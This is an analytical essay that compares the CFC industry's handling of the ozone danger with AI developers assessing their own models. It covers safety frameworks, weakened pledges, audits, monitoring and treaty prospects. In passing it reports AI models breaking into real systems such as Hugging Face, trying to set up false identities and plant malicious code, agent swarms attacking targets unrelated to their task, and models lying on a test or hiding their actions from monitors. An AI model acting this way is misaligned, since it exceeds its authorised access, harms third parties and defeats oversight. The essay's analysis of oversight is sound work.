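Some AI researchers already doubt the rigour or neutrality of industry research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, several of whom expressed such doubts. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, thought it a problem that people trust the labs for employing the best scientists. But the interviewees also valued the companies' data on how people use AI. Only one of the 17 worked in industry, and the study was mainly about research with human subjects, so it can't show how often these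 doubts are justified.

### What staff may publish

When a company dislikes a result, the easiest response is to keep it private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They describe documents Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, which contained internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. More recently, four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including in virtual reality. They said Meta had deleted evidence and its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some kinds of data. Meta said any deletions were to protect children's privacy.

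A company can also tilt results without hiding them. Scientists often judge a result by its p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were none. In one study of Facebook's benefits, Meta's researchers accepted p-values up to 0.1. When Meta's researchers and academics jointly studied possible harm to the 2020 election, they used a stricter method that corrects for testing many effects at once. They found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stayed off Facebook. The corrected p-value was 0.076, so they called the effect not significant, though it was below the 0.1 limit used in the benefits study. The correction is good practice, but applying it only to harms makes the product look better.

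Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote an essay arguing a position, not a survey of cases, and most of their examples are about social media. They infer from the leaks that much more research remains hidden. That's plausible, but the leaks can't show how much more there is.

Their main example about language models is Timnit Gebru, who they say lost her job at Google after refusing to retract a paper on the models' problems. Google said it had accepted her resignation. In a later case involving research on jobs, WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that the company's economic research was in danger of becoming advocacy.

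On misalignment, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have published quite embarrassing findings, including Anthropic's long risk reports. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) wrote that AI firms had become increasingly opaque about their safety results, but most of these disclosures came later. Companies may now be more willing to publish findings about a model's bad behaviour than research on unemployment, which angers voters more. A few cases can't establish that, but they are a reason not to judge a company's openness by its safety papers alone.

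### Staff who warned in public

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an exit agreement or later disparaged the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the restriction on criticism.

The next month, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to ban criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks the signatories feared didn't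 involve breaking the law.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he described the world as "in peril" and said how hard it was to let values govern actions. He named no hidden hazard, so the letter is better evidence of his unease than of a suppressed finding. POGO noted that by October company insiders were among the industry's critics.

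California law now provides part of what the 2024 letter called for. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects reports to managers or the authorities, not to the press.

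The EU's protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. It includes contractors, and can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it applies to breaches of the law, so someone worried about a legal but reckless experiment might get less help from it than from California's act. In 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect people nationwide who report AI dangers.

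The CFC case suggests that raising warnings internally isn't enough, since DuPont changed its policy only after the northern ozone findings became public. The law protects an AI researcher who tells a manager and then the state of California, but neither the manager nor the state has to tell anyone else.

### Is the alarm itself a strategy?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's method. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. On this view, AI executives talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians will worry less about discrimination, deepfakes and other existing harms, and this talk also makes the executives seem like the only people able to control what they have built. Hiscott similarly suggests that regulators who believe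 the warnings may rely on the companies for guidance and give them more control over their own oversight.

The argument is worth taking seriously because companies do benefit from seeming both powerful and responsible. Kayser-Bril also notes that executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, such as Elon Musk, didn't pause. Musk was setting up a new AI company that month. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic never signed that letter. In May 2023 they signed a different statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority and didn't promise a pause.

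His European evidence is weaker. He says that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the language of existential risk in September 2023 and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. But the act that the EU passed in 2024 kept its rules on discrimination and other present harms. Even if the companies were trying to distract Europe from regulating them, the act also gained duties, absent from the Commission's 2021 draft, for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

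He also wrote in April 2026 that the warnings relied more on films like *The Terminator* than on facts. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their models broke into real organisations' systems, and British government testers, who had no commercial interest, have also reported a case. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they give the warnings some basis in fact.

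The same company can also dispute one risk and warn about another. Kayser-Bril mentions that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court this year that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Google owns YouTube, and researchers in another of its businesses warn about risks that nobody has fully proved.

### Telling sincere warnings from useful ones

A warning can be sincere and still help the company that gives it. To judge whether the company believes the warning, readers can look for actions that would make sense only if it did.

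Giving up revenue is some evidence that a company believes the warnings. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to fix security flaws. But announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. Admissions of incompetence are better evidence, because the theory that alarm is marketing doesn't explain them. Anthropic disclosed that it had left the biological weapons filters off for eleven months and had missed a set of transcripts when searching for break-ins. It may have disclosed these failures partly because outside reviewers or journalists might have found them anyway.

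A company that believes its own warnings should support rules even when they would hurt its business. Anthropic has proposed letting governments block dangerous models, which would hurt Anthropic because it sells little besides AI and has some of the most capable models. Its support for tighter export controls on chips is weaker evidence, because those would mainly hold back Chinese competitors. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against it. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, complained at the time that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed an actual bill. OpenAI's reason, that it preferred federal rules, was consistent but also convenient. Developers have also weakened some of their own safety pledges, which is hard to reconcile with growing alarm.

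The best-known former employees of AI companies have said that their companies weren't worried enough. If executives were exaggerating the danger to impress people, one would expect some former employees to say so. But this evidence is lopsided, because people who join safety teams tend to be worried already, and someone who leaves thinking the danger is overblown has little reason to write an open letter about it.

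Internal documents would be the best evidence. The public learned from them that tobacco and asbestos companies knew more about the harm than they admitted. For AI, the damning document would instead show an executive privately dismissing a danger that the company advertises. But the early emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that Altman was sincerely worried about AI and concluded that he should build it. In 2015, before OpenAI existed or had anything to sell, he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first.

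## Does the CFC record support letting AI developers assess their own models?

The CFC record supports letting AI developers study their own models, but not letting them be the only judges of the results. CFC makers paid for good research and still missed the decisive danger. Outsiders could correct them because anyone with the right instrument could measure CFCs. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model unless the company gives them access or the law requires it to.

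Anthropic doesn't defend self-assessment as a permanent arrangement either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. For now, developers mostly decide both themselves.

### Who chose what to investigate?

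CFCs had been on sale for about four decades before anyone published the ozone warning. Their makers chose their own research projects, and none of these dealt with ozone before 1974. AI developers start from a better position because they deliberately look for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's list of risks includes help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and AI that automates AI research. The company has promised a risk report every three to six months, which must also cover internal models if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

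But the companies still write the lists and can shorten them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service instead of its main safety framework, according to Fortune (2025). When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, guess in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. Five months later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The timing was awkward, but the shorter list did no obvious harm because Anthropic treated the break-ins as a misalignment problem.

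OpenAI made a worse mistake when it failed to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The CFC industry's chemists went wrong in much the same way in the early 1970s. They decided how hard to look for harm based on how dangerous they thought CFCs were, and they underestimated the danger.

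### Who could check the evidence?

Rowland showed in 1975 that the makers' emissions figures for CFC-11 were too low, and he needed nothing from the makers except those figures. Outsiders can also test an AI model once it is on sale. But most of the evidence about an unreleased model is in the company's own records, such as the model's training history, test results and transcripts of what it did.

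CFCs were also easier to check than AI models because they didn't change. A good measurement of how CFC-12 absorbs light was still good ten years later. AI models change every few months, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. So outsiders would need to keep reassessing the models.

Anthropic's policy lets it remove material from its public risk reports to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Since July the company has had to disclose that each cut exists, and at least 200 employees must see the complete version. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the cuts are so large that readers can't judge the conclusions. The company decides whether a model is highly capable. Its officers, its board or its Long-Term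 Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee it, decide whether the cuts are that large. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, but a less open management could stop inviting reviewers and still comply with the policy if the trust didn't object.

### Who decided what followed?

DuPont's senior managers decided when to stop making CFCs, but Congress and the EPA could restrict the product, and customers could refuse to buy it.

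At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the safety policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the trust afterwards, unless the decision relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' models, in which case both must approve it. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, top management can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

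Governments can also step in, sometimes much faster than they did with CFCs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, using an export-control directive and citing national security. That is a blunt tool, and it came after the release. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model during training would first need to know it was dangerous, and would probably have to learn that from the developer.

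### From "reputable evidence" to thresholds

DuPont never defined the "reputable evidence" that would make it stop producing CFCs. AI developers have been much more specific. In their safety frameworks, they name abilities that a model might acquire and state what they will do if it acquires them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework then requires enough safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

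A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective growth is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the speed would fit two such years of progress into one, so growth would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

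Even this definition leaves a lot to judgement. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the doubling test isn't met if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making it dramatically faster than it would be without them. As an invented example, suppose growth without AI's help fell to 3 times a year and AI tools brought it back up to 9. AI would have doubled the speed of research, but growth would still be 9 times a year, far below the 81 that doubling the overall pace would produce. Anthropic excludes a steady pace because it wants to catch runaway acceleration. That's a sensible aim, but it means AI could account for half of progress without meeting the test.

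Still, these thresholds are a big improvement on DuPont's pledge, because outsiders can read each definition and argue that a model has met it.

They have also worked at least once. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra before it concluded, on 1 September, that the model had reached the Critical level. That was a much lower bar than the "probable harm" that Ward had wanted governments to find before restricting CFCs. OpenAI said that its new security standards had been very expensive and had greatly delayed its research.

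OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle more loosely. He wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that abilities were outstripping safety, Axios reported. If that feeling determines whether OpenAI acts, its pledge is closer to DuPont's than its framework suggests.

### What happened when models got close

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to be confident about this, and that the decision took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

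Two weeks later Anthropic published a new version of its policy that removed the lower threshold and kept only a higher one. It also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

The timing looks bad, but it has a more innocent explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic also published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

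Anthropic's main argument is that one developer can't make AI safe by pausing on its own, because if others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

Another of Karnofsky's arguments matters more for self-assessment. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, he said the old policy had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements because of it. Any pledge of this kind has the same flaw, because a company that promises to stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it, and a stronger promise gives it a stronger reason. An outside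 assessor would solve this problem better than a weaker promise does.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to like it more. They think it is better for the company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a promise it won't fulfill, and they point out that it kept its existing safeguards. They also value the new risk reports, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

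OpenAI, too, began rewriting its framework when its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023. A company that changes its rules as soon as they start to matter deserves some suspicion, but it may also have learned something. One way to tell is whether the new rules are stricter or looser for an equally dangerous model.

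By that test, OpenAI's practices have become stricter. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it said that it trains models without internet access, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Anthropic's policy became weaker on stopping but stronger on disclosure. Both companies can still change their rules whenever they like.

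### Clauses about rivals

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took rivals' models into account when judging their own. The six were the three companies in the table, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

| Company | Original framework | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: would loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | October 2024: might lower them if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
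| OpenAI | 2023: no clause about rivals | April 2025: may adjust its safeguards if a rival's model reaches High or Critical without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: no clause about rivals | February 2025: its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. September 2025: removed this, but may still lower security if other public models are as capable and less secure |

The case for these clauses is strongest for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a weapon will go to the model with the weakest safeguards, so one careful company may not protect anybody. CFCs were different, because every tonne did the same damage whoever sold it. If DuPont had stopped selling them and its rivals had replaced only half of its sales, the ozone layer would still have suffered less damage.

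Accidents are more like CFC emissions. As Williams and colleagues point out, harms such as bad health advice grow with the number of people using a model, so another company with weak safeguards adds to the total. The same goes for misalignment, since a rival's model breaking into other people's computers gives OpenAI no reason to watch its own model less closely.

It's also hard for companies to judge each other's safeguards, since they keep many of them secret. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival in question and would announce any change. If companies judged each other accurately, this would stop standards from falling below those of the least careful company. But suppose two companies take turns matching each other and each time underestimate the other's safeguards by 10% (an invented figure). After ten rounds, their safeguards would be at 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original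 level. Repeated two-year delays of CFC limits would have added up in the same way.

Anthropic's current policy instead starts from a modest set of promises and adds to them if rivals do more. For example, if all competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, and will delay its own models until it does. If clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will also delay its own if it lacks strong safeguards. This is better than a promise to lower its safeguards to match a rival's. But both promises apply only when Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information.

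### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its Summer 2026 index. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ for its plans to keep control of highly advanced AI. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

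The finding about pledges is easy to confirm from the companies' own documents, but the grades are more debatable. The institute and several of the reviewers were already very worried about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. The reviewers also relied mostly on public information, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more without becoming any safer. They considered evidence only up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's pause in August. OpenAI paused even though it had weakened its pledge, which suggests that a company's written pledges are only a rough guide to what it will do.

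Mistral replied that the index penalises open models. Anyone can download and study its models, which Mistral presents as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is the closest AI comes to the CFC case, in which anyone could measure the chemicals in the atmosphere. Downloadable models also share a drawback with CFCs, because nobody can take them back once they are released.

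The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, checked whether companies had followed their own rules. Gallagher describes its findings and how three of the companies responded.

- In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
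- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project thinks this rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't fully put in place. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.
- Google's framework calls for new safety tests after a material increase in performance. In the same month, it released an update whose score on a reasoning benchmark was 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose tests still applied, and later added that it had done further tests.

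OpenAI's reply is at least arguable, though two outside experts who read the framework thought the wording was clear. xAI's reply is much harder to accept, because xAI had chosen the test and the limit, and its model was well over that limit. DuPont could avoid its pledge because the terms were vague, but xAI avoided a precise one by deciding that it didn't apply. There was no independent body to rule on the question in either case.

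Gallagher also criticises Anthropic for satisfying California's law with a less detailed document than its voluntary policy. Anthropic says it wants the voluntary policy to concentrate on the worst risks, and that it deals with legal requirements separately. But the state can't enforce the more detailed promises in the voluntary policy. The penalty for breaking the law is also small, at most $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic was reportedly taking in close to $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every half hour.

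### Pooling the companies' data

CFC makers sent their production figures to their trade association, which published the totals. AI developers could do the same with safety records. Each company would tell a neutral organisation how often its models had got round a restriction, how serious each case was, and how much of the models' activity it had monitored. The organisation would set common definitions and publish the combined figures. A company that is reluctant to be the first to admit to fifty incidents might agree to report them if several others did the same.

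OpenAI has begun to address a related problem, the lack of a common yardstick for progress. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time, partly to help establish such a yardstick.

Pooling data would hide less about each AI developer than it did about each CFC producer. Twenty companies reported CFC production, but if only four AI developers took part, each could subtract its own numbers from the total and learn the average of the other three.

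Rowland could check the CFC totals against the air. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare the companies' records with incidents that outsiders discover, such as break-ins that the victims report. If the two lists are independent, the total number of incidents is roughly

(incidents on the companies' list × incidents on the outsiders' list) / incidents on both

Suppose the companies find 20 incidents, outsiders find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. The two lists together contain 25 different incidents, so both groups missed about 15. The estimate would be too low if some incidents were hard for anybody to spot, but the public would still learn more from it than from the companies' count alone.

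### A company scientist on an independent panel

DuPont found the Ozone Trends Panel's results harder to dismiss because McFarland had helped check them. A government institute or scientific academy could set up a similar panel on a question that affects all the leading AI developers, such as how often models hide what they are doing. Most members would come from outside the industry, with one or two from the developers. The company researchers would know where monitoring tends to fail, and they could explain the results to their managers.

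AI researchers would find it harder to be neutral. Many own shares in their employer, which may sell little besides AI. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers of its risk reports from having any financial interest in the company. A panel could apply the same principle by letting members who work for AI companies answer questions about their employer's models but not vote on assessments of those models.

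The evidence would also be harder to get. The ozone panel used records from ground stations and satellites that DuPont didn't control, while an AI panel would need companies to hand over material they wouldn't want a rival's employee to see. Some of that material would have to go only to the panel's outside members. The panel should also set its publication date in advance and not let companies change it, because DuPont acted only after the ozone results were public.

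### Measurement by outsiders

CFC makers paid for the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment, but outside scientists ran the network that grew out of it. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the evaluators and keep the data.

The UK AI Security Institute already does some of this work. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests. For example, models tried to set up false identities online and to slip malicious code into open-source software. Two of the 19 actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Testers who work with several companies' models can make comparisons that no single developer can.

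Outsiders would also need to see what models do in ordinary work inside the company, and reading a few transcripts wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts. At that rate, an outsider would have to read about 141,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing even one break-in. People can't read that many, so outsiders would need automated search tools. Ideally, these tools would use a model from a different company, because a model trained by the developer might share the developer's blind spots.

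### What would an audit add?

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts regularly audit frontier developers, much as accountants audit company finances. Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true, and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and best practice elsewhere. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

To do this, the auditors would need access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of the company's computing use and decisions, and staff to interview. Their access would depend on which of four levels of assurance the audit aimed for. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which corresponds to the best current practice, for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach the next level soon, which means giving auditors more private information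 and relying less on the company's word. At the highest level, which nobody yet knows how to reach, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

This probably wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. METR has six people with near-staff access at Anthropic, and a team of that size at each of the nine companies in the index would be 54 people. It would be harder to find 54 people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies for their income. Continuous monitoring could be expensive, though. If auditors ran a second system like OpenAI's, the overhead could double from about 20% of the computing power being monitored to around 40%.

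The more serious drawback is that each additional auditor might leak a trade secret or help someone steal a model. Details about how a company speeds up its research could also help a reckless competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. Those summaries could be unreliable if the company's own model wrote them, since a misaligned model would then be reporting on itself.

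Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test or hope to audit AI models, so they have a stake in it. But the companies have moved towards it too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs stronger public institutions that would test models before release and support independent assessments.

An auditor can still only judge a company against some standard, and Gallagher argues that checking a company against rules it deliberately made easy won't achieve much. Brundage and colleagues partly answer this by letting auditors choose their own measures and widen their inquiries when they find something worrying.

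Audits would help less with a danger nobody has thought of. Auditors visiting the CFC makers in 1973 would have found careful toxicity tests, sound work on smog and honest measurements of the gas in the air. The makers would have passed, because no standard covered ozone. Audits should therefore be combined with access for a few researchers who have no checklist and are as free to pursue an unanswered question as Rowland and Molina were.

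## Would warnings from AI developers lead to a treaty as CFC science did?

Warnings from AI developers probably won't lead to a treaty as CFC science did, because two things that led DuPont to support a treaty are mostly missing. DuPont had substitutes it could sell, and it expected the US government to restrict CFCs even if other countries didn't. AI developers have no safer product that does the same job, the US government is threatening them with few restrictions, and armies want their products. In other ways the prospects are better than they were for CFCs, because developers have described the danger much more openly than DuPont did and some of their leaders say they want a limit that binds everyone.

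### The conditions of 1987

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the Montreal Protocol depended on political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all favouring the same policy. In a 2026 review of the treaty's success, Jehn also credits its limits on trade with countries that did not join. The table compares the main conditions with the position of AI today.

| Condition | CFCs, 1986–88 | AI, late 2026 |
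|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Fewer than half a dozen major ones | Nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index |
| Small part of income | 0.5% at Hoechst, perhaps 2–3% at DuPont | Nearly all at OpenAI and Anthropic, far less at Google and Meta |
| Measurable harm | Ozone loss, and tonnes of CFC | Incidents, and computing power used in training |
| Visible shock | The ozone hole | Break-ins during tests |
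| Feared domestic law | EPA decision due by November 1987 | State disclosure laws and a voluntary federal review |
| Gain from a common rule | A market for dearer chemicals | Relief from a race |
| Substitute | HCFCs and HFCs, in development | None that performs as well |

Nine companies is not many more than the CFC trade had, and few others could join them quickly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite an estimate that perhaps 30 organisations could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. But most of the big CFC producers were in allied countries, while the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumed that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Benchmark comparisons since then suggest a smaller gap.

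DuPont's figure in the table is a rough estimate. Glas put world CFC sales at $3 billion a year. If DuPont still had about a quarter of the market, it sold about $750 million of CFCs, or 2.5% of its total sales of around $30 billion. A company can lose that share without much harm, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no sales left without AI.

Yet a company's dependence on AI is a poor guide to how it behaves. Meta earns its money from advertising and refused to sign the EU's code of practice, while Anthropic sells little besides AI and has asked for the most regulation. One reason may be that a rule slowing AI development would let companies keep selling their existing models, whereas the CFC phase-out took a product off the market. Such a rule would still hurt AI companies because investors pay for expected growth, and Axios reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were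 preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Tonnes of gas and units of computation

Negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol could set limits on CFCs in kilograms. Most proposals for an AI treaty instead limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference.

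A tonne of CFC-12 also does the same damage whenever a factory makes it, but a given amount of computation produces a better model every year, because training methods improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example for automated research. A model that needs C operations today will need

C / 3ⁿ

after n years. In the four years that could pass between reviews of the Montreal limits, 10²⁵ FLOP would shrink to 10²⁵ / 81, or about 1.2 × 10²³. A cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year just to keep out the same models. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months, and no treaty as slow as Montreal could do that unless it left the job to a technical body.

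Computation is also only a stand-in for harm. Scientists could measure ozone directly, but tests of AI models can't certify that a model is safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. He wants researchers to design tests that would persuade policymakers on their own, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. A positive result would be AI's closest equivalent to the Ozone Trends Panel's report.

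Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe before going further. Ward and Peterson had much the same argument about CFCs in 1976. Peterson's rule is harder to apply to AI because developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, as Miotti and Wasil concede, so a strict version would amount to a ban.

### Has AI had its ozone hole?

The public understood the ozone hole easily, and hardly anyone needed to follow the chemistry. Jehn, drawing on a sociologist's study, explains that people already knew about protective shields from *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, and that they could act on the news, for example by staying out of the sun.

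The closest AI equivalent is the July incident in which OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it helped convince him that companies must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he admits the incident is easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. His forecast also comes from the head of a rival of OpenAI, though he says Anthropic should act as if the incident had been its own.

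So far the break-ins have alarmed people in the industry more than anyone else. Scholefield and colleagues think the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to be required to report incidents. Waiting for a bigger shock would be riskier with AI than it was with ozone. The ozone hole appeared over a nearly uninhabited continent and grew over years, which left time to negotiate. A serious AI accident might do most of its damage before governments could negotiate.

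British scientists found the ozone hole without help from a CFC maker, but outsiders may find it harder to detect an AI crisis. In a report on preparing for such a crisis, Chatham House (2026) warns that private companies control most of the data on AI's abilities and failures, so governments could be slow to learn what had happened.

### Why would a company want a treaty?

In 1986 DuPont wanted an international limit on CFCs partly to avoid an American one that would not have bound its European rivals. AI developers have less domestic regulation to avoid, since California's law mostly requires disclosure and the federal review of new models is voluntary. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Vice President JD Vance has even said that AI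 companies are "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*), which DuPont was not doing in 1980.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with American rules and extending them abroad later. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If they're right, AI differs helpfully from CFCs, since the American aerosol ban did nothing to hold back ICI.

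If American models were seven months ahead and China carried on at full speed, the United States could delay a dangerous ability by at most seven months before China developed it first. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Gaining that much time would require either that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress or that China agrees to slow down as well.

Companies face a similar problem among themselves, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies would be better off if they all held back, but each company does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. A common rule would therefore benefit AI developers, but it would not create a new market for them, so their gain would be harder to quantify in a budget than DuPont's was.

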